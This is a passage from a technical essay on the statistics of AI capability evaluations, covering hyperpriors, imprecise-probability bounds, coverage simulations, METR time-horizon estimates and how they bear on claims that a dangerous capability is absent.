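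For a claim that a system lacks a capability, a scale of 1 is a more defensible default than 0.1. Röver and colleagues consider overestimating the spread less harmful than underestimating it, within reasonable limits, because overestimating moves the analysis toward treating the groups separately. But a half-normal prior with scale 1 gives only a 0.3% chance of a spread above 3 logits, so it still nearly excludes families that are close to all-or-nothing. A half-Cauchy prior with the same scale gives such spreads a 20% chance. The shape of the prior's tail can therefore matter as much as its scale when the results are all failures.

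### Reporting a set of priors

An analyst who can't defend any single hyperprior can calculate the result for many and report the range, an approach called *imprecise probability*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a method that uses this approach and has the same structure as the beta model here. The mean has a Beta(a, b) prior, and the concentration has a gamma prior with constants c and d. The analyst gives a range for each of the four constants, and the method computes the lowest and highest posterior probabilities across all combinations.

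The paper introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a Beta(5, 9) posterior with mean 0.36. If each of the prior's two parameters can range from 1 to 3, the posterior ranges from Beta(4, 10) to Beta(6, 8), and its mean from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38 for the mean, which is too narrow for these priors. The single prior gives a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.61, while the 95% intervals across the whole set run from 0.09 to 0.68.

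The extra width, unlike the rest, shows how far the conclusion could move if a critic substituted another prior from the set. It doesn't mean that the coin's rate has some further probability of lying in the outer parts of the range, because the analyst hasn't assigned probabilities to the priors themselves. The HIP-LLM paper therefore advises readers to treat its intervals as robustness bounds.

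In the paper's sensitivity analysis, a and b mostly move the result up or down, while c and d mostly change the width of the range. Of these last two, d has the stronger effect because raising it lowers the concentration and weakens the pooling. The analyst therefore has to think hardest about c and d, even though they are the furthest from anything an expert could observe.

The paper also compares HIP-LLM with HiBayES on simulated data, in which 1,900 answers cover four kinds of task and the true overall success rate is 0.586. When both methods know how often each kind of task occurs in use, the 90% interval from HiBayES is 0.546 to 0.601 and the widest one from HIP-LLM is 0.545 to 0.610. The second is about 18% wider, and both contain the true rate. So a set of priors costs little when there are hundreds of answers per group and the target is an average over the groups tested. (The paper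 calls the priors in HiBayES non-informative, which isn't true of its prior on the spread.)

Letting the hyperparameters vary widens the interval much more when there are few attempts and no successes. In its main experiments, HIP-LLM lets a and b range from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. Applied to our five families, these ranges produce upper bounds for the population mean from about 0.05 to about 0.83. The highest comes from a prior with an expected success rate of 0.92 and families in which the system succeeds at almost every task or almost none. A developer who reported 0.05 to 0.83 would tell the reader almost nothing. This isn't a fault in the paper's experiments, because its ranges were chosen for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions.

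Part of this width arises because a and b have separate ranges. This allows combinations that the assessor doesn't believe, and the reported range has to cover them. In the paper's example of how to choose the ranges, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, which the paper translates into values of a from 8 to 18 and of b from 2 to 4. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives an expected rate of 0.67, well below the assessor's minimum of 0.8.

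A related approach from software engineering shows the danger more clearly. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers every prior that agrees with the few judgements an assessor is willing to make, and reports the worst posterior result. Suppose that all five families share one rate, and the assessor will commit only to a 70% probability that it is at most 0.05. The worst prior puts that 70% exactly at 0.05 and the other 30% just above it. Fifty failures are then equally probable at both rates, so the probability of a rate above 0.05 is still 30% after the evaluation.

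If the assessor also puts half of the total probability at or below 0.01, the worst case falls from 30% to 7%. According to the paper, its worst-case priors are degenerate, with their probability concentrated at single points, and the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The usefulness of the bound therefore depends on how much of the prior the assessor is willing to specify.

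For a short evaluation, I would vary only the assumption that people dispute and keep the rest simple. In the example with two extremes, that assumption is the prior weight on all-or-nothing families. Once the weight passes about 6%, fifty failures leave more than a 5% chance that an untested family is wholly solvable. A developer who wants to claim less than a 5% chance has to use evidence from other models or other tasks to argue that 6% is too high. More attempts at the same five families won't help if the system keeps failing.

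## What coverage studies show

Coverage studies compare priors in simulations because nobody knows the true success rates behind real results. The researcher chooses the true rates, and a program generates results from them, computes an interval by each method, and repeats this thousands of times to measure each method's coverage. Most of these studies come from general statistics and use normally distributed measurements of several groups. Here, each group corresponds to a task family.

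### Plug-in intervals with few groups

The simplest test estimates the mean across groups but treats the spread as known. *Exact and Efficient Inference for Partial Bayes Problems* (Qiu, Zhang and Liu, 2018) works through this case with the between-group variance equal to the measurement variance, which gives a shrinkage weight B of 0.5. Under its formulas, plug-in intervals have 89% coverage with two groups, 93% with five and 94% with ten, and the last two figures match those calculated earlier. The paper's own interval has exactly 95% coverage for any number of groups. A full hierarchical model with a flat prior on the mean gives the same interval in this case, so it removes the whole shortfall.

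Accurate coverage is harder to achieve when the spread must also be estimated. Qiu and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets per setting, with the true spread either equal to the measurement error or half of it. They compared the plain plug-in method with Morris's correction, the Laird and Louis bootstrap, a bias correction by Carlin and Gelfand, a full Bayesian model with a flat prior, and their own method. Only their method reached 95% coverage at every number of groups.

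The full model's coverage also fell short. Its coverage is right on average over the spreads that are plausible under its prior, but this simulation holds the true spread at one value. The method of Qiu and colleagues calculates the distribution of the estimation error for every possible spread and uses the worst case, so its intervals are wider. The gap between the methods closes as the number of groups grows.

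A plug-in method applied literally can have coverage far below the 93% above. With five groups and a B of 0.8, the estimated spread is zero in 47% of data sets. The intervals then have zero width, so coverage is at most 53%. The maximum is 62% with ten groups and 84% with fifty. Most analysts would notice an interval of zero width, but an estimate slightly above zero lowers coverage nearly as much and is easier to miss.

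*Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods* (Nguyen and Gupta, 2023) seems to show the opposite, with standard empirical Bayes intervals for one of ten groups containing the truth in 94.3% to 94.8% of about 1,000 runs. However, these intervals include an extra variance term for uncertainty about the spread, so they are not plain plug-in intervals. In two of the three settings, the true spread is also five or ten times the measurement error, so B is at most 0.04 and the groups hardly affect one another's estimates. In the third setting, B is 0.5, but the formula failed to produce an interval in about 3% of runs.

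The results are therefore evidence that a correction works, at least when the mean is known, as it was here. Nguyen and Gupta also propose an interval whose coverage is guaranteed for any number of groups. It contained the true value in nearly every run and was about twice as wide.

### When the assumed shape is wrong

Plug-in methods and full models usually assume a shape for the distribution of true rates across families, such as a normal or a beta distribution. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2021) shows that a nominal 95% interval based on a normal distribution can have coverage as low as 74% when that shape is wrong, even if the analyst knows the mean and the spread exactly.

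The worst case arises when pooling is almost complete. Each family's interval is then roughly the overall mean plus or minus 1.96 times the spread. This range contains 95% of the true rates if they are normally distributed. But if 74% of families sit exactly at the mean and 13% lie just beyond the range on each side, 26% are outside it, even though the mean and spread are unchanged. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, caps the share outside at 1/1.96², or 26%.

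Giving the hyperparameters a prior doesn't fix this problem, because uncertainty about them doesn't cause it. A full hierarchical model with a normal shape would have the same fault even with unlimited families, because averaging over the mean and the spread doesn't change the shape. A plausible bad case for dangerous capabilities is a system that fails at most families in much the same way but is very good at one or two.

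Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that coverage falls by less than five percentage points if B is at most 0.7. In the beta model, that limit corresponds to a concentration of about 23 with ten attempts per family, but only 7 with three.

They also ran simulations that help separate the effect of assuming the wrong shape from the effect of error in the estimated hyperparameters. They combined six shapes with four ratios of spread to measurement error and repeated each of the 24 designs 2,000 times. The table gives each method's lowest coverage in any design, with the measurement error known.

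| Number of groups | Normal shape, spread estimated | Normal shape, true spread | Robust interval, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| 200 | 81.0% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| 500 | 85.1% | 85.6% | 94.3% |

With 100 groups, estimating the spread lowers coverage by nearly eight points, in addition to the loss from the wrong shape. With 500 groups, estimating the spread barely lowers coverage, but coverage is still more than nine points below 95%. These differences are rough because the worst design may differ from column to column. If a study found 79% coverage, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole shortfall to neglected hyperparameter uncertainty, since the larger part comes from the wrong shape.

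The robust interval in the last column has the same centre as the usual one but a larger multiplier. Armstrong and colleagues choose the multiplier so that coverage is at least 95% for every distribution with the estimated variance and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). Across the designs with 100 groups, the robust intervals were on average about 23% longer than the normal ones. If the distribution is normal and B is no more than 0.9, the robust interval is at most 11.4% longer.

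The method needs many more families than a dangerous-capability evaluation has, because its guarantee holds only as the number of families grows and five success rates are too few to estimate kurtosis usefully. Its reasoning still gives a rough idea of how much wider the intervals may need to be. If pooling is almost complete and the analyst assumes only the spread across families, a safe multiplier is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, instead of 1.96.

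### Average coverage and coverage for one family

The coverage discussed so far is an average over families. A method with 95% average coverage can have 99% coverage for ordinary families and far less for unusual ones. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, points out that coverage for a sufficiently unusual group can be arbitrarily close to zero, and that this applies to any Bayesian interval, whether or not it uses plug-in estimates.

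The cause is the pull toward the mean. In the normal model, suppose that a family's true rate is δ spreads above the mean, and that the analyst knows the mean and the spread. Partial pooling lowers the estimate by B × δ spreads on average, but the interval's width doesn't depend on δ. The coverage for that family is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1-B}}-\delta\sqrt{\frac{B}{1-B}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1-B}}-\delta\sqrt{\frac{B}{1-B}}\right)$$

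where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance of the family from the mean | B = 0.2 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 spreads | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 spread | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 spreads | 88% | 78% | 65% |
| 3 spreads | 76% | 41% | 5% |

Coverage in every column averages 95% if the true rates are normally distributed, because families three spreads from the mean are then very rare. That average is of little use to a developer whose model has such a family. When the interval for a family far above the mean misses the true rate, it is nearly always too low, so the report understates the rate for the most dangerous family.

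Coverage for success rates can be exactly zero. Suppose the analyst fixes the prior mean at 0.2 and the concentration at 20, and the system's true rate in one family is 0.7. Even if the system succeeds in all ten attempts, the posterior is Beta(14, 16) and the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.64, so no possible result gives an interval that contains 0.7.

A full hierarchical model is less exposed because an unusual family increases the estimated spread, by an amount that depends on the number of families. If all but one of J families have the same true rate, the odd one lies (J−1)/√J sample standard deviations from the average, or 1.8 for five families, 4.2 for twenty and 6.9 for fifty. Adding families therefore improves average coverage, but adding only ordinary ones can make the interval for a lone dangerous family worse.

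Extra families help if they reveal real variation. *Learning from a lot* (van de Wiel, te Beest and Münch, 2017) returns to the batting averages of 18 baseball players, where a normal prior seems to pull the best players too far toward the average. Adding 10,000 more players made the pull much weaker, because the larger data set gave a much better estimate of the spread.

Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, measured how coverage varies across groups in a simulation based on radon levels in Minnesota homes. They treated the observed mean and variance in each of 82 counties as the true values and generated 10,000 data sets. Plug-in intervals had about 95% coverage on average, so a plain plug-in method can do well on average with this many groups. Coverage for individual counties ranged from about 91% to 98% and was lowest for counties whose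 means were far from the overall mean.

Yu and Hoff also propose intervals that have exactly 95% coverage for every group. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Their intervals divide the 5% unevenly, based on data from the other groups. Since the two parts always add to 5%, a bad guess about where the group lies makes the interval wider but doesn't reduce its coverage. In the simulation, these intervals had an average width of 1.60, compared with 1.61 for the plug-in intervals and 2.28 for ordinary ones.

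That reduction is unusually large, partly because some counties had only a handful of homes, which made their ordinary intervals very wide. Armstrong and colleagues cite an older result showing that, when the measurement error is known, no method that guarantees 95% coverage for every group can shorten the expected interval by more than 15%. Partial pooling can shorten intervals by far more only because it gives up that guarantee for groups far from the average.

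The constant-coverage method assumes normally distributed measurements, but ten pass-or-fail attempts produce a binomial count. For a single family, an evaluator can use the exact binomial interval, which ignores the other families. In the earlier example with 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 successes, the 95% interval for the last family is 0.35 to 0.93. The coverage guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator singles out that family because it had the most successes. The evaluator can fix this by computing a 99% interval for each of the five families, since the chance that any of them misses its family's true rate is then at most 5%. The interval for the last family becomes 0.26 to 0.96. Partial pooling with a fixed concentration of 20 gave 0.21 to 0.54, and a reader who saw only that interval would think a rate of 0.7 had been ruled out.

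### Simulated AI evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues designed their simulations for AI benchmarks. For independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval based on the central limit theorem has 92.5% coverage. The same design implies about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Much of the shortfall occurs because the estimated standard error is zero when the model gets every question right or every question wrong, which happens half the time with three questions.

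A fixed Beta(1, 1) prior does well in this test. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from more concentrated distributions instead, the prior's intervals were too wide for small data sets, but this excess width disappeared fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Fixing a flat prior is therefore mostly harmless when the questions are independent and the goal is to estimate their common success rate.

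Their clustered design is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It draws an overall rate from a uniform distribution and a concentration from Gamma(1, 1), then a rate for each cluster, then the answers. The target is the overall rate, or population mean in the terms used here. They compared intervals that ignore the clusters, including the Bayesian one with a fixed flat prior, with a full hierarchical model and with the *cluster-adjusted standard error*, which Miller had recommended for AI evaluations in 2024:

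$$SE_{\text{clust}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,t}(y_i-\bar y)\Big]^2}$$

Each answer y scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, ȳ is the average score, t labels the clusters and N is the total number of answers. The formula adds up the deviations from ȳ within each cluster and then squares the sum. If answers in the same cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

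Only the full hierarchical model had the right coverage at all four sizes. Adjusting for clusters is much better than ignoring them, but the adjusted interval's coverage was too low for small data sets. In the five-family example, with 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 successes, the adjusted standard error is 0.117, about twice the unadjusted one. It is still 11% too small because the formula squares deviations from an average estimated from the same five rates. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it is meant for a standard error that is known exactly. If the observed family rates were normally distributed, coverage would be 85% with five families, 90% with ten and 94% with thirty.

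The full model's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation drew its true values from the model's own prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. Even the hyperprior of Longjohn and colleagues would pass the same test if the true concentrations were drawn from it. But on data from the clustered design, that hyperprior would behave almost like complete pooling, and its coverage would be roughly 60% with ten attempts at each of five families and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

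Bowyer and colleagues partly answer this objection. They repeated the clustered simulation with overall rates drawn from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), then with the rate fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The model kept its uniform prior throughout. Coverage of its intervals stayed close to ideal, so the result doesn't depend on a correct prior for the mean.

However, all these checks drew the concentration from Gamma(1, 1), the distribution that the model assumes. They therefore did not test the prior for the spread, which matters most when there are few families. Under Gamma(1, 1), the probability of an intraclass correlation below 0.1 is only about 1 in 8,000, so the model assumes that similar families are very unlikely. If the families are similar, the model's intervals for the population mean will be too wide, which is the safer mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

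### Fixed and full models on the same results

We can compare fixed and full models using a small example in which the truth doesn't come from a prior. Suppose a fifth of all families are wholly solvable and the rest wholly unsolvable, so the population mean is 0.2. An evaluator draws five families at random and makes ten attempts at each. The number of solvable families among the five is zero in 33% of evaluations, one in 41%, two in 20% and more in 6%. A method's coverage is the total probability of the results for which its interval contains 0.2. All three methods below use a uniform prior on the mean.

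| Treatment of the spread | Results for which the interval contains 0.2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts independent (spread zero) | one solvable family | 41% |
| Concentration fixed at 9 | one or two | 61% |
| Full model, Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior | none, one or two | 94% |

The fixed treatments fail most often when none of the five families is solvable, which is also when the evaluation looks most reassuring. The upper end of the interval is then 0.07 if the analyst treats the attempts as independent and 0.10 if the concentration is fixed at 9, compared with more than 0.28 under the full model.

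If all families instead share a success rate of 0.2, treating the attempts as independent gives 95% coverage, and the full model's intervals are wider than necessary. The example therefore shows only that being wrong about the spread does much less harm with a full model, not that full models always have better coverage. A full model with a hyperprior as narrow as that of Longjohn and colleagues would do about as badly as the first row of the table.

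None of the simulations above uses results from a dangerous-capability evaluation. An evaluator could approximate a coverage study on real results by running a set of inexpensive tasks thousands of times, treating the long-run success rates as the truth, and checking how often intervals from ten attempts contain them. This would check the intervals for families that had been tested. For untested families, the evaluator could leave out one family at a time and check whether the interval from the others contains its rate, but five families give only five checks. If the checks were independent, a method with 95% coverage would pass all five 77% of the time, and a method with 75% coverage would pass all five 24% of the time.

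## Time-horizon estimates as a test case

METR's *time horizon* expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. A 50% horizon of two hours means that, according to a fitted curve, the system has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR published the underlying results, which other analysts have since fitted using fixed constants, estimated hyperparameters and full Bayesian models. The current suite has 228 software tasks in about 80 families, enough to test assumptions that can't be tested with only five families.

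### From task lengths to an interval

Each task has a human time t, usually the geometric mean of the times in which skilled people completed it. Each system attempts each task about eight times. METR then models the success probability as

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where h is the 50% horizon and the slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h(1/4)^(1/β), so a shallow slope puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% one.

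METR fits h and β separately for each system by maximum likelihood. It weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, which reduces the influence of large families, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four. By the design-effect formula, 16 tasks with intraclass correlation ρ count as 16/(1+15ρ), which equals four when ρ is 0.2. In general, the weights imply a correlation of 1/(√n+1), which is one third for a family of four. The weights therefore act like a fixed assumption about how similar a family's tasks are. The assumption matters little in this suite, since dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

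A three-level bootstrap produces the interval by resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects both the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, wrote for METR in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

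That month METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which gives a rough check on the intervals. METR lists old and new estimates for seven systems, and six of the new ones fall inside the old intervals. The exception is an older version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. Even one miss in seven is slightly worrying, because most of the old tasks stayed in the suite and the estimates should have moved less than they would with an entirely new set. But the seven estimates share their tasks, so they are far from independent checks. METR also thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which a bootstrap over the old tasks can't account for.

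### A fixed penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, when METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* logged a correction, the fitted curves were not true maximum-likelihood fits. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explains the mistake in an analysis for METR. The program had been maximizing

$$C\sum w\,\big[S\log p+(1-S)\log(1-p)\big]-\beta^2,\qquad C=10$$

where S is the observed success rate on a task and w is the task's weight. Dividing by C leaves the log-likelihood minus β²/C. Apart from a constant, −β²/C is the logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and variance C/2. The program was therefore finding the peak of a posterior under a fixed normal prior centred on a slope of zero, at which task length would make no difference to success. The strength of this prior also depended on the scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by ten has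 the same effect as multiplying C by ten.

The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Suppose the data fix a strong system's success rate at 70% on two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon is 8.2 hours and its 80% horizon is 49 minutes. Lowering the slope to 0.5 changes these to 10.9 hours and 41 minutes. For a weak system that the data fix below 50%, a shallower curve lowers the 50% horizon instead. This is the pattern that Barry reports. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. (The code still contains the penalty, but with C at 100,000 it has no practical effect.)

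The main harm was therefore a shift in the estimate. The prior's effect on the width of the interval is harder to predict. It narrows the interval by reducing how much the slope varies between bootstrap samples. But an error of δ on the log-odds scale moves log h by δ/β, so a shallower slope magnifies the other errors. An error of 0.3 multiplies the horizon by 1.65 if the slope is 0.6 and by 1.82 if it is 0.5. A fixed prior that pulls the slope toward zero can therefore widen the interval, even though it holds a hyperparameter constant. In either case, the bootstrap couldn't reveal the mistake, because it used the same penalty in every refit.

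Kwa and colleagues had tested the effect of regularization, the general name for such penalties, and found that it made little difference. However, they varied the penalty between 0.01 and 0.2 without trying zero, and they measured its effect on the growth trend across systems. Horizons grew from two seconds to nearly two hours over the period they studied, so an error of 20% in the latest ones barely affects the trend. The same error matters much more to someone deciding whether a particular system has passed a threshold.

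### One slope for every system

A penalty toward the average slope might make sense even if a penalty toward zero does not. Barry tried this form of partial pooling and found that predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as he strengthened the penalty. He therefore compared the limiting case, in which all systems share one slope, with the alternatives. For each pair of a system and a task family, he refitted the curve without that system's attempts at that family and then predicted their outcomes. The shared-slope model did best on both of his measures, squared error and log-likelihood.

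For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system measured at the time, the shared slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours, while a slope fitted to that system alone gives 12 hours. The individual slope is unreliable because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the curve for long tasks. It is also sensitive to failures on very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success, and a few careless failures make the curve shallower. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the results were strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

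This is complete pooling, which did badly in the earlier examples with five families. It works here because Barry pools only the slopes, estimating each system's horizon separately, and because each slope is hard to estimate alone. His test shows only that estimating the slopes separately adds more error from noise than it removes, so the true slopes may still differ. The test also scores predictions rather than intervals, so an interval that assumes a common slope could still be too narrow.

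### Family effects fitted by maximum likelihood

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replace the family weights with an explicit model of how families differ. Their fullest model gives each task i a difficulty θ_i and each system j an ability α_j:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij})=\alpha_j-\beta\theta_i,\qquad \theta_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\xi_{\text{family}}+\varepsilon_i$$

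The function f is a flexible increasing curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The family effect ξ and the task effect ε are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviations may change with task length. Another parameter allows for dependence between attempts. If attempts are independent, the shared-slope model predicts that a system's attempts at a task will all have the same result about 60% of the time, but in the data this happens 83% of the time.

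Nguyen and Fithian estimate all the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood, then plug in the fitted standard deviations to average the success probability over the family and task effects. With 79 families, errors in the fitted spreads should usually matter much less than they would with five. They may still matter for the longest tasks, because the suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and the model lets their spread differ from that of shorter tasks. The paper contributes point estimates, so computing intervals with the spreads held fixed would be a further step.

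To test the model, they split the families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, using four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. The model beat the shared-slope baseline on all 12 combinations of score and weighting, mostly because of systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. In the data, tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, and a straight line can't follow this flat stretch. Some of the new estimates there fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so fixing the shape of the curve can matter more than resampling error. For the strongest systems, the different curves nearly coincide.

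*BRIDGE* (2026) also estimates difficulty from AI results, but it combines several benchmarks and finds no such bend. It reports that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The flat stretch may therefore be a feature of METR's tasks rather than of software work in general. The bend also has little effect on how the systems compare. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so the choice of f mainly affects how ability converts into hours.

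### Typical and marginal horizons

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a full Bayesian model to the same data. In the model, each task has its own slope and a difficulty that varies randomly around a straight line in log human time. This variation is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

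Because of this spread, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The *typical* horizon is the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which its success rate, averaged over all tasks of that length, is 80%. The two agree at 50%, where easy and hard tasks balance, but at 80% the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter. The marginal horizon better predicts success on a randomly chosen task.

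Moss first argued that METR reports something close to the typical horizon and overstates ability at 80% success by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimate was about 15 minutes, while Moss's were 21.1 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one. Kwa replied that METR's curve is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits it to all attempts at all tasks of each length, easy or hard. Barry agreed, and Moss withdrew his claim that METR's method gives the typical horizon, but doubted that it gives the marginal one.

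A simple calculation supports Kwa's reply. A system with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 1.4 on tasks of typical difficulty has a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes, which is Moss's figure for Opus 4.5. Averaging over difficulties with Moss's spread lowers the 80% horizon to just under an hour, not far from METR's 42 minutes, whereas Moss's marginal figure was 5 minutes. The spread of difficulty alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the 5-minute figure, and Kwa wrote that he wasn't sure what did.

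Barry's own Bayesian model also used marginal horizons, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. If that factor applies to Opus 4.5, his estimate and Moss's differ more than fifteenfold. Barry suspected that the difference came from how the models treat human times. Many tasks have only an estimated time, and Moss's single spread parameter counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Averaging over the parameter's uncertainty does not correct this. Barry calculated horizons using only tasks that people had actually completed.

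Moss treats the human times as known, and says this makes his intervals too narrow. His priors came from AI coding tools, and he did no sensitivity analysis, though he expected the priors to matter little with so much data. Korenblit, a data science student, later added a model of the timing errors, which had heavier tails than Moss had suggested. Raising the standard deviation assumed for estimated times from 0.8 to 1.25 on the log scale did not change the results much.

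| Analysis | Uncertainty or variation it includes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| METR | choice of families, tasks and attempts | shape of the curve, family weights, human times |
| Nguyen and Fithian | differences between families and tasks, dependence between attempts | fitted spreads, human times |
| Moss | abilities, task difficulties and their spread | human times, shape of the growth trend |
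| Korenblit | as in Moss, plus errors in human times | form of the timing errors |

Fixing the shape of the growth trend can make a forecast interval considerably narrower. Moss fitted four shapes, which explained the past results about equally well. With exponential growth, his 95% interval for the date when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With a quadratic trend in ability, which accelerates, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other shape is right.

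### Which uncertainty is largest

The table compares the main sources of error in the 50% horizon. The figures come from Barry's analysis and apply to recent systems, mostly Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different sample of tasks | often a factor of two either way |
| Different success curve | down by up to 35% |
| Only the private tasks | down by 40% |
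| Correction for errors in human times | down by about 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is plausible |
| No penalty on the slope | down by up to 20% |
| No family weights | less than 10% |

Barry concludes that the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, and that estimates generally stay within the published intervals under reasonable changes to the statistical model. The effect of leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, supports his first point. Nearly all of the resulting drop in the estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on those tasks.

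The correction for human times is the least certain. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because their recorded times are too high, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. Barry estimated this bias by adding noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Correcting for it lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

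When one source of error dominates, adding a smaller one barely widens the interval. A 95% interval that spans a factor of two either way has a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale. Adding an independent modelling error with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 20%, raises the total to 0.41 and the factor from 2.0 to 2.2. This calculation assumes that modelling errors are equally likely to raise or lower the time horizon. Most of Barry's changes lower it, so widening the interval equally in both directions would be a poor correction. For example, using only private tasks and correcting the human times together gives 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, less than half the original estimate.

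### From 80 families to five

In a biological or cyber suite with five families, the choice of tasks should matter even more. If the error comes mainly from the choice of families, its size on the log scale is proportional to 1/√J for J families, so going from 79 families to five would multiply it by about four. An error of a factor of two in either direction would become a factor of about 16. The spread between families also becomes much harder to estimate. If the family effects are normal and we ignore noise within families, the standard error of the estimated spread is about 8% of its value with 79 families and about a third with five. Software results that show little harm from a plug-in method are therefore weak evidence that it is safe in a small suite.

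Small suites also lack a predictor of success as good as the time a task takes humans. METR can compare a one-hour task with a four-hour one because, above about 30 minutes, success falls fairly regularly with length. With only two virology tasks, an analyst can't tell whether any such measure predicts success. The analyst can't use the software horizons themselves either, since Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so its estimates of spread are a more reasonable starting point for a prior on narrow cyber tasks than for one on biology.

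The finding that repeated attempts at a task add little information is more likely to carry over. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third is 0.5, the intraclass correlation within tasks is two thirds, and eight attempts at one task provide about as much information as 1.4 independent attempts.

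A larger suite can also have too few long tasks to measure a system's horizon. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a system succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the assumed curve determines its estimated horizon, however many shorter tasks the suite contains.

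## From an interval to a claim that a capability is absent

A developer usually needs to know only whether a success rate is below a *threshold rate* p₀, the level at which the developer would delay a release or add safeguards. The developer can check whether the one-sided 95% upper bound is below p₀, or calculate P(μ > p₀ | data), the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the threshold. The two checks always agree, because the bound is below p₀ exactly when this probability is below 5%.

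For a system that failed all fifty attempts across five families, the upper bound on the population mean is 0.057 if the families are identical and 0.39 if each is all-or-nothing. Both bounds are below a threshold of 0.50, so either supports a claim that the capability is absent, but neither supports that claim at a threshold of 0.02. The assumed spread across families changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the two bounds. For example, the probability that the mean exceeds 0.10 is 0.9⁵¹, or 0.5%, if the families are identical and 0.9⁶, or 53%, if each is all-or-nothing.

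### A test for absence

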